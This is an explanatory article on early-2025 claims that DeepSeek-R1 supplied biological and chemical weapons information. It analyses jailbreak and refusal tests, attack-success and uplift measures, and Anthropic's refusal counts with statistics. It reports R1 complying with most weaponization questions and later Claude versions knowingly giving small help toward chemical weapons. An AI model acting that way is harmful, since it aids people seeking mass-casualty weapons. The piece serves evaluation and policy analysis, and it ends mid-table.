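# Early 2025 claims that DeepSeek-R1 supplied bioweapon and chemical-agent information

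## DeepSeek-R1 and what a weapons-information test measures

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. Over the next three weeks, several American companies and a newspaper said that R1 would give out dangerous information that rival models withheld. Some of these accounts concerned biological or chemical weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, made the claim about biological weapons. The network-equipment maker Cisco and Enkrypt AI, a start-up that sells safety testing for AI models, published test results, and the Wall Street Journal reported its own test. Anthropic then raised the matter with the US government in March, June and September.

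These similar claims rest on quite different tests. Some testers only counted how often R1 declined to answer, while others also judged the quality of its answers. Testers also differed in whether they asked directly or used prompts meant to get around refusals. They may not have tested the same system either, since "DeepSeek-R1" can mean model files run on a private server or a chatbot on a phone.

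### The model and its release

In its release note of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1, a technical paper, a chat website and a paid programming interface were all available that day. The company also put online R1's weights, the 671 billion numbers that are adjusted during training and together make up the model. Their MIT licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model at the time, kept these steps hidden. R1 shows them, as did the November 2024 preview version that *Reasoning Revealed* compared with o1. Dangerous detail can therefore appear in the visible reasoning even when the final answer is a refusal. Testers have to decide whether to count such detail, and DeepSeek's own later safety evaluation scores R1 both with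 and without it.

R1 came close to o1 on ordinary tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical paper, reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems against o1's 79.2, and 71.5 per cent against 75.7 on graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Within days R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. By late January it was in the mainstream technology and financial news, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, attributed the attention to R1 being the first reasoning model that people could easily get hold of, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek's page for the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing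 model files, has more than 11,000 likes, though likes are a weak guide to how many people run a model.

On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released an updated version, R1-0528, again with open weights. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, DeepSeek moved API customers to the new version automatically. The same code could therefore reach one model in early May and another in June, so a test result without a date is hard to interpret.

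### What DeepSeek reported about safety

The January paper is mostly about teaching a model to reason. Guo and colleagues started from an existing DeepSeek model and trained it in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand worked examples, meaning that they continued its training on chosen questions and answers.
2. They applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens those that score well, to problems in mathematics, coding and science.
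3. They fine-tuned again on a broader collection that included writing and factual questions.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning on requests of all kinds.

In the last stage of training, the scoring rewarded harmlessness as well as helpfulness and covered the whole response, including the visible reasoning. DeepSeek's paper does not list the kinds of harm this training covered or mention biological or chemical weapons. R1 scored lower than DeepSeek's previous model on a set of factual questions in Chinese (63.7 against 68.0), which DeepSeek attributed to R1 refusing some questions after "safety RL". So R1 had some training to refuse, and that training had a measurable effect on at least that set of questions.

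The January paper by Guo and colleagues reported no safety tests. It included no benchmark of harmful requests, no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and nothing on weapons. DeepSeek may have run such tests privately, but outsiders had no company figures to compare with their own until a later edition of the paper added a safety evaluation.

DeepSeek also released versions of R1 that had even less of this training. R1-Zero, an experimental model, learned only from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Six smaller "distilled" models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, learned by imitating about 800,000 sample answers, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. IBM warns that, despite their names, the distilled models are fundamentally different from R1. Unlike R1, they fit on modest hardware, so someone who reports running "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop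 very probably ran one of them.

### Weights, programming interface and app

A tester can question R1 by downloading the weights and running them on her own machines, by sending requests through a programming interface to a company that runs the model, or by typing into DeepSeek's website or phone app. The website and app use R1 only when the tester turns on "Deep Thinking" mode, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

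When someone runs downloaded weights, they query the model directly, so any refusal has to come from its training. A hosted service can add filters, and Guo and colleagues describe the one on DeepSeek's own service in the later edition of their paper. Software checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model with a page of rules, one of which covers advice on making weapons and controlled biochemicals. The result determines whether the system withdraws the reply. Guo and colleagues do not say when DeepSeek switched the filter on, or whether it covers the programming interface as well as the app, so a tester in January 2025 may not have encountered it.

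The best-documented case of the two layers concerns politics rather than weapons. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China that R1 would not answer properly and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. They found this behaviour both in the online chatbot and when running the weights on a private machine, so at least part of it came from training, either through DeepSeek's own choices or through the data it used. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to teach the distinction between behaviour in the weights and behaviour enforced by outside filters, and adds that outsiders cannot see where the boundary lies in closed models.

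Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 are available only as hosted services, so testing them against R1's bare weights compares a model plus whatever filters its developer runs with a model on its own. That may be a fair comparison for someone choosing between products, since those are the options available, but it is much weaker evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

Other companies also host R1, with their own settings. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* lists the May version as a ready-made service from July 2025, or as a model that customers can deploy themselves. Some companies have altered the model itself. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, and published the new weights as R1 1776, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Users are likewise free to alter any refusals that DeepSeek might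 train in. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, writes that there is no permanent way to impose safety limits on a model once it is freely downloadable. Some critics later argued from this that built-in refusals matter little in open models.

Chance also affects the responses, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. For their own benchmarks, Guo and colleagues typically put each question to R1 between 4 and 64 times and averaged the results. A single alarming reply quoted in a news story doesn't show how often R1 would give one.

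### Refusal, capability and uplift

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request, and its refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. It complies when it answers, whether or not the answer is correct or useful. Capability is how accurate and complete its answers are. Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other sources. Adler, who led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, describes uplift as help beyond what people could manage with a tool such as a search engine.

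An invented example about bread shows how much a chatbot's willingness to answer can differ from its knowledge. Suppose two companies forbid their chatbots to discuss sourdough, and a tester asks each bot the same twenty questions about it. Bot A answers all twenty and gets two right. Bot B refuses eighteen and answers the other two correctly. The tester then persuades the second company to lift its ban temporarily, and Bot B gets nineteen of the twenty right.

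| | Refusal rate under the ban | Correct answers with no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 0% | 10% |
| Bot B | 90% | 95% |

Today, only Bot B could teach someone to make sourdough, if its ban failed. A headline about refusals would still make Bot A look like the dangerous one, because Bot A has no working safeguard. That is a real failing, and it would become serious if the next version could teach someone to bake.

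Neither column measures uplift. For that the tester needs people. She might give a hundred beginners a cookbook, and another hundred the same cookbook plus Bot B with the ban lifted, and count the decent loaves:

uplift = (success rate with the bot and the cookbook) − (success rate with the cookbook alone)

If sixty people succeed in each group, the uplift is zero, even if the bot answered freely and correctly. If eighty succeed with the bot and sixty without it, the uplift is twenty percentage points. Getting from a good answer to a finished product may be harder with weapons than with bread. Adler acknowledges that obtaining laboratory materials could be a bigger obstacle than know-how, but he is not comfortable relying on that.

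The measures also affect one another. A model that refuses questions during a capability test looks less able than it is, unless the tester excludes those questions or uses a version without safeguards. Clark's testimony reports R1's scores on biology tasks separately from its refusals of weapons questions, so readers can judge each on its own. Many early public claims about R1 did not let readers do this.

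Even counting refusals takes some judgement. Only 2.7 per cent of the political prompts that Naseh and colleagues gathered drew an open refusal. The rest drew a stock statement of the Chinese government's position, with no reasoning shown. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have scored nearly all of those statements as answers. Weapons questions can draw similar replies, such as a history of a treaty when the question was about something else.

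### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A plain request asks for the information directly, while a jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, a Fortune article on Cisco's test, calls such prompts trick questions. A model could refuse every plain request and still answer every jailbreak. Testing with plain requests shows whether the model has any working safeguard against a person who makes no effort to get around it, while testing with jailbreaks shows how well the safeguard holds up against a person who does.

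The percentage in the Fortune headline is a fraction:

attack success rate = (harmful requests for which the tester obtained an answer) ÷ (harmful requests tried)

If a tester makes 40 requests and the model answers 30, the rate is 75 per cent. Naseh and colleagues calculated the same kind of rate for their political prompts and found that their own jailbreak got past R1's restrictions in about 97.86 per cent of cases.

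The reported success rate depends on how testers count successes. Some allow one attempt per request, while others allow many and count a success if any of them works. Suppose a model complies on one attempt in ten and, for simplicity, that the attempts are independent. The expected rate is then 10 per cent with one attempt per request and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, with twenty. The tester, or more often another language model acting as judge, must also decide what counts as an answer. A judge that accepts any reply in a willing tone will report a higher rate than one that checks for usable content, and few judges of either kind can tell whether the chemistry is correct.

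The denominator can also be misleading. Public collections of harmful requests mix weapons with fraud, hacking, harassment and much else, so a model could answer 80 requests out of 100 and still refuse all five that concern weapons. Unless the overall rate is 100 per cent, readers need a separate figure for weapons to know whether the model answered those requests. Neither figure measures the quality of the answers.

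### The claims in order of date

Dyos wrote on Sunday 2 February 2025 and dated Cisco's report to the previous Friday. "CBRN" in the table stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Date (2025) | Who spoke | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Enkrypt AI | Adversarial prompts in several categories of harm, CBRN among them |
| 31 January | Cisco, with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania | 50 jailbreak prompts covering several kinds of harm |
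| Early February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Anthropic's in-house questions on biological weapons |
| About 8 to 10 February | Wall Street Journal | Journalists' own attempts to get harmful material from the model |
| March, June and September | Anthropic, in statements to the US government (Jack Clark's testimony in June) | Anthropic's in-house testing; the June testimony covers both capability and refusals |

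## Dario Amodei's statement of February 2025

Amodei made his claim towards the end of a long interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*. Schneider (2025) published the interview on 5 February and listed "DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about bioweapons" among the topics. Much of the conversation was about American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei had just defended in an essay.

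In the ChinaTalk transcript, Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take concerns about "AI system autonomy", the risk of AI systems acting on their own, seriously. He then brought up Anthropic's tests of whether models can produce biological weapons information that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. The DeepSeek model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, in that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

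Amodei seems to have been speaking off the cuff. He had just warned about autonomy, which a bioweapons test doesn't illustrate because it concerns misuse by people, and a few sentences later he widened the warning to include misuse. It would be unfair to parse the remark like a technical paper, but reporters had little else to go on, and what it can support depends heavily on its wording.

### What "no blocks" means

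Amodei described a test of whether a model can produce hard-to-find information, which requires the model to have that information or work it out. But the reason he gave for calling DeepSeek's model the worst was that nothing stopped it from answering, which is a result about refusals rather than capability. He didn't say whether the answers were correct.

Amodei's words fit a model that supplied hard-to-find information, but they fit equally well a model with no blocks and little knowledge of virology, which would also try to answer every question. He may have meant that DeepSeek's model did supply the information, since "this information" refers back to the hard-to-find kind, and he may have seen scores that showed it. But if the model had known more about bioweapons than any other that Anthropic had tested, that would have been a much bigger story, and it would be hard to reconcile with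 what he said next.

Anthropic's usual testing method may explain why Amodei described one thing and reported another, though this is a guess. Later that month, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for its new model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the weapons tests in it, the testers used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the safeguards, when one was available. Anthropic would not have had a version like that from DeepSeek. If its testers put their standard questions to the ordinary DeepSeek model and it answered them, they would have noticed that it didn't refuse. In that case, "no blocks" was a by-product of a capability test, and the capability scores existed but Amodei didn't mention them.

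The word "blocks" is also ambiguous, since it could mean trained refusals or added filters. Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic had released something that day to make models much harder to jailbreak, and Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, a newsletter from the same week, reported on Anthropic's new "constitutional classifiers", a system for preventing jailbreaks. But according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), Anthropic only began deploying additional safeguards to detect and block bioweapons-related outputs in mid-2025. So when Amodei compared DeepSeek's model with Claude in February, he probably meant mostly trained refusals.

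"Absolutely" is a strong word too. R1 had some training to refuse, though it may still have refused nothing that Anthropic asked. How much that tells us depends on the number of questions. If a model refuses a share *r* of such questions, and each answer is independent of the others, then

chance of seeing no refusals in *n* questions = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A model that refuses 14 per cent of the time would still show no refusals in about one in twenty tests of 20 questions. With 200 questions per test, a model that refuses about 1.5 per cent of the time would have the same chance of showing none. Later descriptions were a little milder. In a written question to Jack Clark (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Haley Stevens summarised his June testimony as showing that R1 answered with "minimal refusal".

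### "Literally dangerous"

Amodei then said he did not think today's models were "literally dangerous in this way". He added that they might be later that year, or perhaps the next, because AI was improving exponentially. "Today's models" includes Claude and its American rivals as well as DeepSeek's models.

This agrees with what he had said earlier in the interview about DeepSeek's release of its weights. He told Schneider that a model's power matters most for security, and that a model that is "not that powerful" is not concerning whether it is open or closed. By that standard, a weak model without refusals shows that its developer is careless, but it isn't yet much help to a terrorist. Amodei worried that DeepSeek might release a much stronger model in the same way, and he advised the company to start taking safety seriously.

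*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* records an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about two months after R1's release. There, Amodei explained what a dangerous model would look like. Anthropic sorts its models into AI safety levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. A model reaches ASL-3 if an unskilled person could follow its instructions to do destructive things that today take, say, a PhD in virology. Amodei thought this would raise the number of people able to do them from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and he said they might reach ASL-3 that year. Once they did, the company would need to stop them from providing the information.

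According to Amodei, refusals become essential when a model is capable enough to help. In February he said DeepSeek's model lacked a safeguard that an ASL-3 model would need, but he did not say the model was close to ASL-3.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card suggests what he had in mind when he said that current models were not dangerous. Anthropic ran two controlled trials in which people had 12 hours, spread over two days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources. Others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans:

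| Participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through Sepal, an outside company | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% |

Anthropic put the improvement at about 2.1 times. It had decided beforehand that an average score of 80 per cent with the model would indicate ASL-3, and its threat analysis suggested that the risk would remain acceptable with an improvement of up to 2.8 times. No one in either group wrote a convincing plan without critical failures. The scores are for written plans, which Anthropic considers a much weaker test than real-world work because they leave out hands-on skill, materials and equipment. It is impossible to tell from the February interview whether DeepSeek's model would have done better or worse.

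Amodei's forecast is hard to assess. Anthropic later activated its ASL-3 precautions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judged that decision largely justified, but found that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. In 2026 Amodei joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling for laws against using AI to make bioweapons. According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, the three warned that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on many biotechnology questions. The best models have clearly gained a lot of knowledge since the interview, but it is less clear how much a beginner could do with it. Neither point shows what DeepSeek's model could do in early 2025.

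### What Amodei left out

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim or repeat the test from what Amodei said. He left out:

- *Which model Anthropic tested.* He spoke of "the DeepSeek models" and then of "the DeepSeek model". Earlier in the interview he had discussed both R1 and V3, the base model underneath it. Anthropic named R1 in later statements.
- *How the testers reached it,* whether through downloaded weights or through a hosted service that may have had filters.
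- *How many questions they asked,* and how often they repeated each one.
- *Who graded the replies,* and whether a vague or evasive reply counted as a block.
- *Which other models they compared it with, and how those scored.* "Basically any model we'd ever tested" could mean five models or fifty. It presumably leaves out the helpful-only versions of Claude, which Anthropic builds to have no safeguards at all.
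- *Whether they used jailbreaks.* "No blocks whatsoever" sounds like a result from plain requests, which would be the more serious failing. If the testers used jailbreaks, the gap between DeepSeek and its rivals might be one of degree.
- *How accurate the answers were.*

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. The questions, or a list of those a model answered correctly, could point people towards useful information. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results from the Claude system card as sensitive, though it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release. But the name of the model, the number of questions and the compared models' refusal rates would not teach anyone how to make a weapon. Anthropic also published average scores, margins of error and the name of the grader for its own trials that month, so it evidently saw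 no danger in releasing such details.

A podcast answer is no place to recite all this, of course. The trouble is that the remark travelled as a test result.

### How the press retold it

On 8 February the Chinese technology news site TMTPost published a short item, *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025). It correctly quotes Amodei's words "the worst" and "no blocks" and explains that Anthropic looks for information that is hard to find elsewhere, but it leaves out his remark that current models were not literally dangerous. It also reports that DeepSeek "produced concerning bioweapons-related data". Amodei had not described anything the model produced, so the item presents a missing refusal as a finding about the content of the answers. Because its opening lines mention R1 as the model that made DeepSeek famous, a reader would naturally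 assume that Anthropic had tested R1, which Amodei hadn't said.

Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI policy, was more careful and quoted the passage accurately and at length. But it ended the quotation at "generating this information", just before Amodei said that current models were not dangerous. Anyone who read only the newsletter would have come away with a worse impression of the model than Amodei had given. Schneider's list of topics also leaves out this caveat, though his word "willingness" is the most exact short description of the claim, since it implies nothing about the model's knowledge.

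Cisco's jailbreak test, which had appeared a few days earlier, caused another confusion. TechCrunch covered Amodei's remark and Cisco's percentages in the same article. Amodei gave no figures, and Cisco's percentages covered many kinds of harmful requests, but at least one commenter on an internet forum mistook them for Anthropic's results on bioweapons. The commenter corrected the comment after another reader pointed out the mistake.

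## What Anthropic told the US government afterwards

Anthropic described its DeepSeek tests to the US government three times in the seven months after Amodei's interview. In March it summed up the results in one sentence, in June it gave figures, and in September it answered a congresswoman's written questions about them.

### The White House submission of March 2025

On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Most of them concern chip exports, security at AI companies, electricity and government purchasing. Anthropic mentions DeepSeek when it asks the government to build its own capacity to test AI models. Critics later saw this and several of Anthropic's other policy requests as a motive for the claims about DeepSeek.

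Anthropic wrote that R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It also wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Anthropic was now distinguishing whether R1 would answer from whether its answers were already a security problem, which Amodei had not done in February.

The detail about malicious wording is also new. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same technical question, so it may be reasonable for a model to answer when the purpose is unclear, but not when the user has stated a harmful one. The detail also suggests that the testers used plain requests, since someone trying to trick a model would normally hide a harmful aim.

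On the preceding page, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic was therefore more worried about Claude's knowledge than R1's, though R1's readiness to share what it knew concerned it more than Claude's. The submission does not include the number of questions asked, a refusal rate or a comparison with another model's refusals.

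Other companies' submissions did not support the claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, OpenAI emphasised political and economic threats from DeepSeek, and Google didn't mention the company.

### The 24 questions in Jack Clark's testimony

The figures came out on 25 June, when Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing on why American AI must lead. According to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), its two senior members used their opening statements to accuse DeepSeek of censorship, propaganda, military links and sending Americans' data to China. Neither mentioned biological weapons in connection with the company.

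Clark covered them in an addendum to his written statement. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which experts had rated as concerning, to R1-0528 and to Claude 4 models:

| Model | Refused | Did not refuse | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| One Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Another Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% |

Clark didn't say which Claude was which. Anthropic had released two Claude 4 models in May, Opus 4 and the less capable Sonnet 4.

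He added that R1-0528 fell well below "the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content, but he did not explain where the threshold came from. One Claude model met it exactly and the other exceeded it by one question. The threshold adds to the comparison with Claude only if Anthropic set it before the test.

An expected rate of 50 per cent also implies that Anthropic did not want a model to refuse every question on the list, perhaps because some have legitimate uses in medicine or defence. In that case, Anthropic would have accepted some of R1-0528's 20 replies from Claude, and a more telling figure, which Clark didn't give, would be how often R1-0528 answered the questions that both Claude models refused.

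He also did not say whether the Claude models ran with added filters. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that only the Opus 4 family has real-time classifiers, programs that block a narrow class of dangerous content. If blocks by those classifiers had counted as refusals, Opus 4 should have had an advantage over Sonnet 4. The two models were only one question apart, so the classifiers probably made little difference, either because the testers had switched them off or because most of the questions fell outside their scope. That would make the comparison with R1-0528 fairer, because it would mostly compare the models' trained refusals.

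### How much 24 questions can show

The 24 questions matter only as a guide to how the models treat such questions in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide written at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. R1-0528 refused 17 per cent of these 24, but its refusal rate across the population could be quite different.

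A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. The method behind it produces a range containing the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed refusal rate (4/24), *n* is the number of questions (24) and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95 per cent confidence. R1-0528's refusal rate on such questions could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 36 per cent. The range is about 31 to 69 per cent for the Claude model with 12 refusals and about 35 to 72 per cent for the one with 13.

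The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would put R1-0528 between 2 and 32 per cent, but it works badly for small samples. If a model refused none of 24 questions, the formula would give a range from zero to zero, wrongly implying that the true refusal rate was known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against this family of methods for small, specialised tests in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, though they consider it appropriate for tests with thousands of examples.

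Fisher's exact test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large if R1-0528 and Claude had the same tendency to refuse. R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 times, and one Claude model refused 12 of 24. If those 48 replies were dealt at random into two piles of 24, the 16 refusals would split at least as unevenly as 4 and 12 about 3 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). For a split of 4 and 13, the figure is about 1.5 per cent (p ≈ 0.015). Both are below the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is much less certain. The observed difference between 4 and 12 refusals is 33 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval, calculated from the Wilson ranges, runs from about 7 to 54.

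Fisher's test treats the two sets of replies as independent, but the models apparently answered the same 24 questions, so a paired test would be better. Almost any model will refuse the more blatant questions, and comparing the models question by question removes this variation between questions. *A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation*, a summary of Miller's guide, lists paired analysis among its five recommendations, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also uses pairing to get more statistical power from the same data.

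McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no results. It uses only the questions where one model refused and the other answered. If the models were equally likely to refuse, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. Suppose Claude also refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused. Then there are eight disagreements, all with Claude refusing and R1-0528 answering. The chance of all eight going the same way, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. If the two models refused entirely different questions, there are 16 disagreements, split 12 to 4, which is much less surprising.

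| R1-0528's refusals that Claude shared | p if Claude refused 12 | p if Claude refused 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.077 | 0.049 |

The evidence is either quite strong or rather weak, depending on how much the questions R1-0528 refused overlap with those Claude refused. Anthropic hasn't published that overlap, but a large one seems more likely, since Claude would probably also refuse a question harmful enough for R1-0528 to refuse.

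These calculations don't correct for problems with the questions themselves. If several of the 24 questions were variations on one theme, the set would provide fewer than 24 independent pieces of evidence. Clark also didn't say how often the testers asked each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions, and finds that the former is typically larger in paired comparisons. Asking each question ten times would have reduced the noise from varying answers.

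The test may also have favored Claude, because Anthropic chose it and trains Claude to refuse what Anthropic considers dangerous. Questions from another company or a government laboratory might have produced a smaller gap.

### R1's scores on biology

Clark also gave total scores out of 100 from a set of tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
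| Original R1 | January 2025 | about 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

R1-0528 refused far less often than the Claude 4 models and scored about a quarter as high as one of them. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, it did about as well as, or worse than, a Claude model from October 2024. Clark estimated from some of the company's national security tests, which also covered hacking and AI research, that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the best American models when they came out.

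These scores don't fit well with the main part of Clark's statement, where he told the committee that systems from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's, without the measures that American companies take to reduce them. On pandemic pathogens, his figures suggest that R1 poses less risk than Anthropic's systems in what it knows, but more in how readily it shares that knowledge.

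Anthropic hasn't published the tests behind the scores, but its system cards describe similar ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a long exercise, developed with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a model had to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols. To succeed fully, the model had to get all 13 subtasks right. The company also used multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and written questions about biological weapons that outside experts marked by hand. For the automated tests, it gave Claude software tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to overcome them.

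This preparation can raise a score considerably. Clark didn't say whether Anthropic prepared R1 as carefully, and a company has less reason to get a good performance from a competitor's model. Less preparation could account for some of R1's deficit, although raising 22 to 80 would take a lot of extra help. Refusals probably don't explain R1's low scores, because it rarely refused. They were more of a problem with Claude. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 refused part of one virology task, so the testers used a version without safeguards for that part.

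The scores in Clark's testimony don't match those in the system cards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Clark calls Sonnet 3.7, got 69.7 per cent on the 13-part exercise in the card but about 50 in the testimony. Sonnet 4 got 55 and 63.5 per cent on two such exercises but "over 80" in the testimony. Clark was evidently using a different combination of tests or a different scoring method, so it would be a mistake to apply the cards' thresholds to his figures. In the cards, a score above 80 per cent on the virology exercises points towards ASL-3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2 precautions.

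Clark wrote that R1 outperformed the latest Claude models in one area, the hardest subset of questions from a test about biological weaponization, and that both companies' models outperformed human experts there. He didn't name the test, give the scores or say how many questions the subset contained.

This exception is hard to interpret. A hard subset is usually small, which makes its scores noisy, and marking answers by hand adds more noise. Anthropic considers the marking of its 33 written weapons questions unreliable, and its published scores support this, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet beating the experts on 17 of them in one card and 18 in the next. If the subset came from a test like that, a few marks either way could have decided the order. Claude might also have lost points by refusing questions, if the testers used the ordinary versions. But R1 may really know more about some specialised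 topics, which an average score of 22 would hide.

Clark wrote that if a model outscored the leading American models on Anthropic's private tests, its capabilities would deserve "national security consideration". R1 had just outscored them on one subset. He presumably meant a lead across the tests as a whole, but a narrow lead can matter because a terrorist with a specific problem needs help only with that problem. Publishing the size of the subset and the two scores would have helped readers judge how seriously to take R1's lead.

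Anthropic did not report any trial of whether people do better with R1 than without it. It did repeat its weapons-planning trial for the Claude 4 models. According to the Claude 4 system card, participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for those using Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for those using Opus 4, both without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Sonnet 4, whose score in Clark's testimony was over 80, therefore raised the average score of written plans by a factor of only 1.7. A model that scored 22 would probably have helped less, though an uplift figure can't be calculated from a test score.

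Doing practical laboratory work is a further step beyond getting information. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude improved performance, but all the participants did surprisingly well, so the trial didn't show much either way.

All of these figures concern biology. Anthropic says in both system cards that it does not run its own tests for chemical risks and relies on analysis by the British and American government institutes. Its statements about R1 are therefore not evidence of whether the model would give out information about chemical weapons.

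### The answers of September 2025

After the hearing, committee members sent Clark written questions. Haley Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was. She began from the premise that R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, while American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied on 10 September by repeating the June counts of 4 refusals for R1-0528 and 13 and 12 for the Claude 4 models. The Claude models therefore answered about half of the 24 requests, so they did not refuse consistently. Clark didn't point this out, but anyone who read his reply alongside the question could see that the counts contradicted the question's premise. The transcript does not list Stevens among the members present at the hearing, so she may have been working from a summary of the testimony that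 omitted the Claude figures.

According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that two later versions of Claude, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Those tests differ too much from the 24 questions for a direct comparison, but they are another reason not to assume that Claude always refuses harmful requests.

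Stevens's phrase "U.S. models" was also too broad. Clark had compared R1-0528 only with Claude, so his figures don't cover OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's models. Yet Clark made the same generalisation in reply to another member, Seth Moulton, writing that most American models include guardrails while Chinese models like DeepSeek "often lack basic safeguards". That may be true, but the 24 questions can't establish it.

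Clark gave no direct answer about urgency. His closest statement was that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", although they often complied with harmful requests. This is the plainest assessment of R1's danger in the three documents, and it agrees with Amodei's remark that the models of early 2025 were not literally dangerous.

Further on, Clark wrote that "uninhibited models like R1-0528 could enhance threat actor workflows" by helping where properly safeguarded models would refuse. The two statements are compatible if he meant that R1 could save malicious people time but not let them do anything they couldn't already do. But Anthropic hadn't reported measuring any time saved.

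### Four descriptions of R1's refusals

| Date (2025) | Description | Model | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
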